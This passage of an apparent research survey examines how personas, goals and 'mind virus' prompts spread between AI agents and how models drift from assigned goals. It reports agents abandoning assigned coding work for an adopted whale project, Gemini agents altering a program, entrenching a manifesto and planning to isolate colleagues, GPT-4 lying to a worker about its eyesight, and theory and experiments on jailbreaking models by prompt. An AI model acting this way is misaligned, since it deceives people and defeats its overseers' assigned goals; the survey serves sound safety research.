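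The similarity between the personas is harder to interpret. Personas used the same vocabulary with users who seemed to have no contact with each other, such as "ache" for the lack of continuity after a chat ends. Lopez thought this might reflect something real about the models, but wanted more research. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that the models had learned from largely the same text, and that users then posted the personas' writings where other users and the developers of later models could pick them up. The essay proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral writings and one without, and asking both neutral questions about the gaps between chats.

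The "viral persona" that Papadopoulos and colleagues found in their experiments uses similar language. This fits the training-data explanation, although their models may also have learned from the Reddit posts. Activity fell in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT 4o for a few days, and Lopez thinks the withdrawal probably caused the drop. If so, the texts depended heavily on one model's tendency to adopt the persona.

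### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, the program whose file layout *Mind Viruses* copied. Within days there were posts founding a religion about crustaceans, discussing machine consciousness and calling humanity obsolete. Many commentators took these posts as signs of what agents do when left alone.

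How much of this people wrote is uncertain. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let people post as any agent. Li then tried to separate agents from people by timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it breaks the rhythm. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

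$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous because their values were below 0.5. Another 54.8% had values above 1.0, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures, that people steered 15% to 20% of active posters. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell whether a person steered any given account, because Moltbook didn't verify who was posting.

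Li's main check on the timing method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new credentials. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, as expected if people were restarting agents by hand. But elsewhere in the paper Li says that scheduled agents came back before people did, so the check is weak evidence for the method.

Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because timing was available for only four of the first posters and only 15.3% of accounts counted as autonomous. Four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$). One theme has a clearer origin. Agents often wrote about "my human", a phrase that Moltbook's instructions had suggested to them.

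Moltbook had a lot of repeated text but little sign of agents persuading each other. About 91% of the posts on Li's six themes started new threads rather than replying in existing ones. This doesn't rule out spread, since an agent could have read an idea in one thread and started another. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for posts designed to spread themselves and found about 2,000, from about 400 authors, but few that other agents had reposted of their own accord. Volume is a poor guide to spread, since four accounts, apparently working together, wrote about a third of the comments Li first collected. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an operator can configure an agent to post spam.

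Of the texts Moltbook's agents read, the company's own instruction file had the clearest influence on them. Each agent fetched the file from the company's server every 30 minutes and worked through it. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and compared activity before and after changes to the instructions. When a new rule banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, promotional posts of that kind fell by 83% there. When a redesigned checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Advice to vote for good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

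Moltbook changed the instructions for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group to separate their effect from that of other events. The cryptocurrency rule looks less effective when measured by cryptocurrency's share of posts, which fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because overall activity was falling anyway. Even so, the instruction file worked much as Grok's system prompt did. People wrote it, software re-applied it, and a new version changed the behaviour of many agents within days.

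### Selection without an optimizer

Nobody ran a search for the best spiral seed, but sharing can do some of a search's work. Suppose that each copy of text $i$ leads to $r_i$ new copies in a round of sharing. This number depends on how often the text brings out the persona, how often a pleased user then posts it, and how many readers try it. After $t$ rounds, the number of copies is

$$n_i(t) = n_i(0)\, r_i^{\,t}$$

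After 20 rounds, a text with $r = 1.2$ will have about 38 times as many copies as a text with $r = 1$ that started with the same number, even if no one compares the two. Users also try the texts in chats with very different histories, so a text that works in only one person's chat should die out, much as averaging over many prompts removes triggers that exploit the wording of a single prompt.

The comparison is inexact for several reasons. A search scores a text by its effect on the model, but people also share texts because they find them appealing, so a moving text with no effect on the model could spread more than one that reliably works. Users reword texts as they pass them on, which makes it less clear what is being selected. Lopez also found that users and their personas designed and tested seeds before posting them, so part of the process did have an optimizer. The main wave lasted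 only a few months, which left time for few rounds of selection.

A text can become very common without being better than its rivals. In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and they used it to pass each other answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied the usernames that 1,201 of them chose. The agents built their names from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". If a fifth of the last thirty names contained a piece, about a fifth of newcomers used it too.

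De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents with no preferences. The agents built each name from three pieces, either copying a piece from one of the last thirty names or, 7% of the time, inventing a new one. The most popular piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 on the real wiki, and the simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki. Some pieces became far more common than others even though none had any advantage.

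The spiral vocabulary could have become common in the same way. To show that selection was responsible, someone would have to collect the seeds that failed as well as those that spread, test them all in fresh chats, and check whether the ones that worked best were shared more than their visibility alone would predict.

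## Is what gets carried a goal or a fixed response?

A text can spread from one conversation to the next whether it carries a goal or only a way of talking. Only a goal would lead the model to take different actions in different situations to reach the same outcome. Few of the experiments so far were designed to test for this, but the results allow a provisional classification.

| What the artifact produces | Example | What would move it up a level | Evidence so far |
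|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed output | The photograph that leads to a stock tip | The altered answer changes with what the user says | Yes, for one simple rule: an image by Bailey and colleagues made a model copy each user's message into an email command |
| Released behaviour | The suffix that stops refusals | The model's character also changes on harmless requests | Zou and colleagues scored the suffix on harmful requests only |
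| Trait | The persona vector for evil | The model takes different actions in different situations, all towards one outcome | Partial: a steered agent sent more messages, but had no other tool |
| Adopted project | Coding agents that start working for whales | The agent gets round new obstacles about as well as one that was simply assigned the project | Partial: the agents used several means, but Papadopoulos and colleagues scored their memory files, not their success |

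The evidence on traits comes from a steering experiment in *Mind Viruses*. The evolved prompts shared a vocabulary of resonance and persistence, so Papadopoulos and colleagues built a vector from the difference between those prompts and plain rewrites that stated the same beliefs. They added it to two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. Each agent had a passion specified in its system prompt and a single tool for messaging other agents. When asked what it wanted to do, an unsteered Gemma agent that loved books planned a reading list, while the steered one messaged another agent to recommend a novel. Stronger steering produced more messages, until Gemma's output became incoherent.

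So a constant vector can change what an agent does as well as how it sounds. But the passion came from the system prompt, and the vector added only an urge to share it. The evolved prompts may also have more strongly encouraged agents to spread their beliefs than the rewrites did. If so, the vector might have captured that encouragement rather than the vocabulary.

### The coding team that turned to whales

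The best candidate for a carried goal comes from a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that dropped its programming work. One agent, whose system prompt contained the evolved text, messaged the others about whale culture and asked what it meant to them. Another, which had been writing a simple cipher program, replied by relating the subject to its own code. The first agent then proposed a project to document underwater listening sites and write software to separate whale calls from ship noise.

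The other agents took it up. One sent its colleagues a technical description of sperm whale click patterns. The agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. One memory file contained a proposal to turn the team's original product, a programming toolkit, into a system for coordinating whale research.

These actions have little in common except that each would help the project, which is the pattern the goal test is meant to detect. A team of Gemini agents that took up the cause of AI supremacy was similarly inventive, altering a program they were supposed to be improving, writing scripts to keep their manifesto in place, and discussing how to isolate colleagues who had not joined. In that discussion, they were at least planning how to deal with an obstacle.

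Evidence of persistence is weaker. In the virus chain, one agent started with its adopted instructions in its system prompt and decided to keep following them. It then noticed old notes about a book-tracking app, asked its partner for the next task, and never passed the virus on. Forgetting the instructions so easily suggests that its goal was weak. Other agents gave up their adopted project when a warned agent argued against it, but an agent can have a goal and still be open to argument.

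By that standard, the assigned goal was weak too. The whale agents were assigned to work through a shared queue of coding tasks, and they abandoned that work after a few messages from a colleague. Judging an adopted project fairly therefore requires knowing how well agents keep the goals people give them.

### Keeping an assigned goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the agent's goal, which was either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget and chose among stocks, some suited to its goal and others to the opposite goal. News stories and emails from stakeholders pressed it towards the opposite goal without directly instructing it to switch.

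The drift score measured how much the share of the budget spent on the right stocks fell, compared with a run without pressure. When the prompt merely stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's only goal greatly reduced drift in all four models. Messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training, for example by saying that pursuing profit could help pensioners.

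An agent that resists pressure may just be repeating its earlier actions. If it bought profitable stocks in the first quarter, it can keep acting in line with its goal by buying them again. Arike and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which repetition would fail. The agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, over 90,000 tokens, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the target had been met, switch to cutting emissions, and sell the polluting stocks it had bought.

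In 240 runs of this test, some with added pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted from the goal, though it sometimes failed to sell enough of its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku often bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, so it followed the new goal when making new decisions but didn't revise its earlier ones to match.

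Two further experiments tested why long first phases caused so much drift. When the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of about the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone was not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their own past turns. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

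Coding agents show a similar weakness when they are pushed towards something their training also favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks and a rule in the system prompt, such as to export user records without removing personal details. They put arguments for doing the opposite in code comments. GPT-5 mini almost never broke this rule without the comments and almost always broke it with them. When the rule instead required privacy, arguments against it had little effect on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but often led Grok Code Fast 1 to break it.

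Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the agents' code for a particular setting or line. This scoring is reliable, but it can't distinguish a goal of protecting privacy from a habit of switching anonymization on. Telling them apart would require a task in which the usual setting exposed people's data and some other step protected it.

### Taking over another agent's transcript

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment experiment with the strict prompt and the goal of profit. Over 30 steps, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift.

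The researchers then varied the models' context. They took a 30-step run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted towards low-emission stocks, and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps. Profit was still the goal in the system prompt, and the pressure continued. They also tested a reversal, in which a model pursued profit for 15 steps and then continued from its own transcript after the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. A third test had no pressure or transcript, only a system prompt and a user message with opposite goals.

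| Model | Continuing GPT-4o mini's run | After its own goal was reversed | System prompt against user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to profit | Switched | Followed the system prompt every time |
| Qwen3-235B | Took up the drift | Kept the old goal | Next best after the GPT-5 models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took up the drift | Switched | Usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually named the right goal but pursued it imperfectly | Switched | Did better than without reasoning |

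Direct pressure comes from other people's messages. Each time the agent declines, its refusal stays in the context as an example of how it behaves, so prolonged pressure can fill the context with examples of resistance. When a new agent takes over from GPT-4o mini, the chat template presents GPT-4o mini's replies as the new agent's own, and the conversation history shows the agent giving way. After taking over, Qwen3-235B wrote about "our commitment to sustainability" despite a system prompt to ignore emissions. It apparently inferred its purpose from the conversation history rather than from its instructions.

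Successors may have continued the pattern for reasons other than copying. Agents received praise in the simulation once they drifted, and a successor might reasonably infer from years of green investment that the fund had changed its policy. The reversal experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the earlier choices there had been correct and the new system prompt was explicit. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning still continued the earlier pattern. With reasoning, Claude identified that its holdings contradicted its instructions and began selling them.

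The way Menon and colleagues measured drift also matters. If $S$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal, $M$ the money in stocks that don't, and $T$ the total available, their score is

$$D = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S - M}{T}$$

When the agent has invested everything, this score is $M/T$, the share in the wrong stocks. Suppose a model inherits 30 equal investments in the wrong stocks and then makes ten more of the same size in the right ones. If prices stay the same and it sells nothing, its score is still 0.75, although every new purchase was correct. Several models behaved roughly like this when they continued a run with a planned change of goal, putting new money in the right stocks and leaving the old holdings alone. This was a failure, since the prompt required them to use the whole portfolio, but it was inertia rather than the adoption of another goal. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5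 Flash took over the drifted run, their own decisions generally increased the drift.

A second setting produced less inherited drift. The agents ordered an emergency room queue under instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models returned to the assigned rule, and only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. It may also help that an agent can reorder the whole queue at every step, with no old purchases to undo.

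The table doesn't support the idea that models drift because they rank instructions badly and let later text override the system prompt. Qwen3-235B was good at following the system prompt over a user's message but inherited drift most readily. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, yet it switched without trouble when its system prompt changed.

These results make long-lasting behaviour a poor sign of a goal. An agent may behave consistently partly because it imitates its own earlier replies. If so, an artifact wouldn't have to supply a lasting goal. It could start the agent on a project for a few turns, and the agent would then continue by imitating the growing transcript. An experimenter could test this by keeping the project's instructions but deleting the agent's earlier replies, then doing the reverse, and seeing which version continues the project.

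### Measuring effort towards a goal

Drift scores record which goal an agent serves, but not how hard it tries. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness by comparing the agent's result $R$ with two others, the result $R_0$ of acting at random and the result $R_c$ it would get by making full use of its abilities:

$$G = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

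Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices would give a height of 15 cm on average, using its full abilities would give 18 cm, and it actually builds a 16.5 cm tower, then $G$ is 0.5. Because $G$ is measured relative to the agent's own abilities, a clumsy agent can still score 1 by using its abilities fully.

To estimate $R_c$, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. Measurements of a block's height were noisy, so a careful agent would repeat them. All the models measured each block fewer times when building a tower than when measuring the height was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

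Another of their tests measures persistence directly. The agent starts building a tower of 15 blocks, the tower collapses partway through, and the agent can rebuild it or give up. Among the non-Gemini models, those that rebuilt more also scored higher on $G$, which suggests that the two tests measure something in common.

Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in the prompt, on models available in early 2025, but the same calculation could be applied to a project the model has adopted. An experimenter could ask a coding agent directly to write a program that separates whale calls from ship noise, then compare it with the program the agent writes after a colleague has persuaded it to take up the project. If the second program were as good as the first, that would suggest that the agent puts as much effort into an adopted project as into an assigned one, while a much worse program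 would suggest that it mostly talked about the project without pursuing it.

Looking inside the model can help explain its failures. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to read the layout of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The decoded maps got roughly 70% of squares right and often blurred the positions of the agent and its goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. But a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance, since more than one of the four possible moves is often correct.

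They also tried to show that these internal maps guide the model's actions, by copying in activations from runs where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. Reading a goal's location from the activations is therefore easier than changing how the model acts on it. Anyone claiming to have found a carried goal inside a model would need to both read the goal and change the model's behavior by altering it.

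### Role-play, real goals and borrowed ones

Even with a perfect record of behaviour, people would still disagree about what counts as adopting a goal. The Haiku agent that abandoned its cipher program for the whales is a good case to debate, because it had a clear assignment, nobody forced it to change, and it went on to make its own plans.

The agent may have been playing a part. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model produces whatever would suit the character established so far, and that the conversation can extend or overwrite that character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a model says it has thought of an object but hasn't settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits the same clues. On this view, the whale agent was never committed to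 whales. Its colleague's messages made a whale advocate the most fitting character, and old task files or a sceptical partner could make a different character fit better.

This explains how easily agents lost their adopted projects. It also fits the Gemini team, which wrote like the rebellious machines of science fiction but rarely did anything truly harmful. But it applies equally to the job the whale agent abandoned, since the system prompt had cast the agent as a programmer. So role-play can't be what distinguishes the adopted project from the assigned one.

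Role-play doesn't rule out passing the goal test either. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model told to play a dishonest car dealer. To play the part well, it has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. It changes its actions to secure the same outcome, as the phone-selling chatbot would have to. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a model can send email or spend money, the distinction between acting for itself and playing someone who does looks "a little moot". They were writing about models without further training, and they say it is unclear how well their account fits models like Haiku.

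On a second view, held by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to software agents built on language models, including one whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Treating the whale agent this way leads to a useful prediction, that it would write to researchers if it had an email account. Describing it as repeating a fixed response would not lead anyone to expect that.

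The goal could be real even if it lasted only a short time, but it has to be stable enough to explain what the agent does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this stability as crucial for language models. The whale agent's behaviour meets this condition within one session of 30 turns, and nobody tested the agent for longer. The prediction that the agent will do whatever its most insistent colleague suggests fits much of the session equally well, but it doesn't explain the steps the colleague hadn't proposed.

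On a third view, the agent was following instructions and the goal belonged to whoever wrote them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) comes close to this view when it describes models as forming their own sub-goals to serve a goal set by a person's prompt. Its example is a safety test in which GPT-4 needed a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA and told the worker that it had poor eyesight. The plan to contact whale researchers could be a similar sub-goal.

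It is hard to identify whose goal the whale prompt expresses. Kimi K2.5 wrote it under instructions to produce a belief that would spread, and the researchers wanted to measure the spreading. Apparently nobody behind the text was trying to save whales, so that goal can't belong to its author the way a wish to sell phones belongs to a shopkeeper. It could belong to the text only in the sense that the text states it.

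An experiment could test the third view against the other two. Suppose the colleague who proposed the whale project later asked the agent to delete its only whale recordings. An agent that was just following its colleague would delete them, while one that had taken up the project would object or save a copy first. The result wouldn't show whether the agent was role-playing or had a real goal, because an agent convincingly playing a whale advocate would object too. If the agent also protected the recordings from other kinds of threats, a defender would have to treat it as having the goal in either case.

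## What pulls a redirected model back to its trained behaviour?

Some redirected agents went back to their old work, like the one in the virus chain that found its notes about a book-tracking app. Others stayed on the new course, as Qwen3-235B did when it took over a drifted investment fund. A simple probability model helps explain the difference.

### The odds between two components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one ill behaved. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's own score is the average over the sentences it would produce. If $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text, then

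$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

where $P_-$ is the ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $w$ is the weight on the ill-behaved one before any prompt. Neither has to be a separate part of the network. Training text comes from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and the formula just sorts them into two groups.

A prompt $s$ changes the weights according to Bayes' rule. The change is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two weights, because the prompt then simply adds a term:

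$$\log\frac{w_s}{1-w_s} = \log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose training has left a weight of one in a million on the ill-behaved component, or log-odds of about −13.8. Suppose also that each sentence of a prompt is about 7.4 times as likely to come from that component as from the other, which adds 2 to the log-odds. After seven sentences the log-odds are about +0.2, so the ill-behaved component is slightly more likely than the other.

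The main theorem says that such prompts exist under three assumptions. The weight $w$ must be above zero. The ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes first. And each further sentence that this component writes must add more than $\beta$ to the log-odds on average, however much text precedes it. Then for any small margin $\varepsilon$, some prompt of about

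$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. In the example, with a margin of 0.1, that takes nine sentences.

Because the formula contains only the logarithm of $w$, making bad behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. If training reduced the weight from one in a million to one in a trillion, reaching even odds would take fourteen sentences instead of seven. Generating 100 replies and showing the user only the best-behaved one would add between two and three sentences to the theorem's bound.

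### Replies count as evidence too

In a conversation, the model's own replies also shift the odds. A refusal is typical of the well-behaved component, so it lowers the log-odds again. Suppose each well-behaved reply subtracts 1.5. The table shows when a user sending the same kind of sentences reaches even odds, depending on how many sentences they put in each message.

| Sentences in each message | Message that passes even odds | Sentences needed in total |
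|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1st | 7 |
| 3 | 3rd | 9 |
| 1 | 25th | 25 |

If each reply subtracted 2, the user who sends one sentence at a time would never redirect the model. Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this under stronger assumptions. Their bound on how much text a user needs grows with how much the model writes, because early replies probably come from the well-behaved component and strengthen it.

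Once the ill-behaved component is more likely than not, the same mechanism works in the other direction. The next reply probably comes from that component, and having that reply in the context makes the component more likely still. This fits the investment experiments, in which both resistance and inherited drift tended to continue.

A system prompt asking for good behaviour also lowers the odds of bad behaviour before the user begins, so under the theorem an attack must be longer to succeed. The warning that nearly stopped infections in *Mind Viruses* may have worked partly this way. However, a system prompt can lose influence as a conversation grows, and the theorem doesn't capture this because Bayes' rule gives a sentence the same weight wherever it appears.

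Wolf and colleagues tried their method on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They couldn't extract a true ill-behaved component, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable, sampled text from the copy and fed it to the original. The original's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what they had estimated from the probabilities. The default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated $\beta$ at about 20, which means that a typical sentence was hundreds of millions of times as likely under the disagreeable copy as under the original. That figure probably reflects differences in style as well as behaviour, because they trained the copy on a collection of short statements.

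### Evidence adds up more slowly

A more direct test comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, with each set describing one character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had already answered in character, then measured the probability that it would do so again. Some runs also used a steering vector for the character. Their formula for the log-odds was

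$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + c\,N^{k}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer in character, $b$ the starting log-odds, $m$ the steering strength, $N$ the number of exchanges, and $k$ a number below 1. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

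Since $k$ is below 1, each exchange adds less than the one before, so the earlier example was too simple in assuming that every sentence adds 2. If the total were $2\sqrt{N}$, for instance, reaching even odds from −13.8 would take 48 sentences instead of seven. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to allow for evidence that weakens with length.

Steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as if the model had started from different odds. Well-behaved text would have to outweigh that amount in every conversation, for as long as the software keeps adding the vector. But Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that pointed towards the character, so they tested how a model moves away from its trained behaviour, not how it returns. They also used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers.

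### The Waluigi conjecture

An ideal mixture has no tendency to return when it writes alone. If the current weight on the ill-behaved component is $w$, and the mixture itself produces the next text $s$, the expected new weight is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{w\,P_-(s)}{P(s)} = w$$

Some continuations raise the weight on bad behaviour and others lower it, but the changes cancel on average. If an attacker has pushed the weight to 77%, as in the second row of the table, and the model then writes on its own until its behaviour settles, it will settle on good behaviour in about 23% of conversations. Only new text from someone else, or differences between real models and ideal mixtures, can reliably bring the model back.

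In the influential essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) predicted a difference of this kind, but in a direction that would be bad for safety. Nardo argued that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. The name comes from Nintendo's Waluigi, the mischievous counterpart of Luigi. Nardo reasoned that rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them, that a detailed description of a character needs only its traits reversed to describe the opposite character, and that stories with a hero usually include a matching villain.

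The essay also claims that long conversations end with the bad character in control, which *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* calls the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture. Polite replies don't rule out a villain, who may be pretending, but one rude reply permanently rules out a sincerely polite character, who would never be rude. Nardo's evidence was a list of early 2023 conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again.

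Readers soon found a mistake in the argument. Suppose Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Each A doubles the odds in Luigi's favour and makes a later B less likely, so the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%. Polite replies are therefore evidence for Luigi, even if each one is weak evidence. Nardo accepted that the transitions weren't inevitable.

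One commenter defended the conjecture on the grounds that models have a limited context window. If a model sees only the last ten letters, the weight on Waluigi can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear. If Waluigi then writes only B, the model will keep writing B. In the toy example, the first B would take about 2,000 letters to appear on average. But with a window of just 100 letters, the wait would be more than $10^{30}$ letters, and current models can read up to a million tokens. The wait would be shorter with real text, which separates characters less cleanly than A and B do, but a limited window still seems a weak reason to expect a collapse.

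The milder claim, that training makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit, has mixed support. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjectured that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each bad sentence shifts the odds further. But the model was also easy to provoke before safety training.

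*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data became worse at keeping characters apart. When they answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more. So harmful training doesn't seem to simply switch a model to an opposite character either. However, these results come from changing the model's weights, which a conversation doesn't do.

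One reader of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* predicted that any collapse would mostly disappear once models had trained on many conversations in which an AI assistant stays in character and corrects small lapses, because models would learn that the rules of fiction don't apply to assistants. If so, the trained character should itself pull a redirected model back, and researchers have since looked for this effect inside models.

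### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each. For each model, they subtracted the average across all roles from the average when it behaved normally. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, runs from theatrical and fantastical roles to the default Assistant, with consultants, reviewers and analysts near the Assistant end.

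Pushing activations away from the Assistant end of the axis made the models more willing to claim a human name or birthplace, and stronger pushes often produced mystical prose. Lu and colleagues also pushed base models, which have had no assistant training, towards that end. Supportive professionals, such as therapists, then appeared more often in the models' output, and talk of a spiritual purpose appeared less often. The character a chat model returns to therefore seems to come partly from helpful people in its original training text.

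Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model by having other AI models play users in exchanges of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant's end. Conversations resembling therapy, and philosophical ones about the model's own nature, moved them well away from it without any attempt at a jailbreak. The models moved most when users pressed them to describe their inner experience, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for a particular literary voice.

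The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Under the log-odds picture, each message adds evidence to a running total, so its content should predict the change better than it predicts the position. Instead, the latest message seems to set the model's position largely afresh, so a model may drift mostly because the conversation drifts. However, the messages aren't independent of what came before, since the user is responding to a model that has already drifted.

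In one example, Lu and colleagues began a conversation with a jailbreak that made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen's activations were back in the normal range, even though the jailbreak was still in the context. Qwen then refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the reruns. A model that had permanently collapsed into a bad character wouldn't do this, but this is only one conversation.

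### Holding a model in place

The software can also enforce the return. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. If $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $h$ the current activation, the software replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Like the adapter in *DIAL*, capping changes only activations below the threshold $\tau$, but it uses the same direction and threshold in every situation. The researchers set $\tau$ near the average for the model's normal replies and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

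Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. The researchers also used these same jailbreaks and tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

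They then replayed conversations that had gone wrong, with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen had assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. With capping, it responded more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized the signs of distress.

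This may not be the only way to measure a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the Assistant. In its experiments, turning individual features up or down also moved a model between the Assistant and role-play. Some of these features were almost inactive while the model was acting as the Assistant.

In *ContextEcho*, long coding sessions made many models answer less like an assistant, which seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant. But Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions, while Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding help. A model might keep its usual manner on the coding task and still answer an unrelated question differently.

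### Drift that levels off

If something pulled a model back more strongly the further it strayed, drift should level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that drift does level off. At each turn, the researchers compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference for staying on task. In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers who wanted to book flights or exchange goods.

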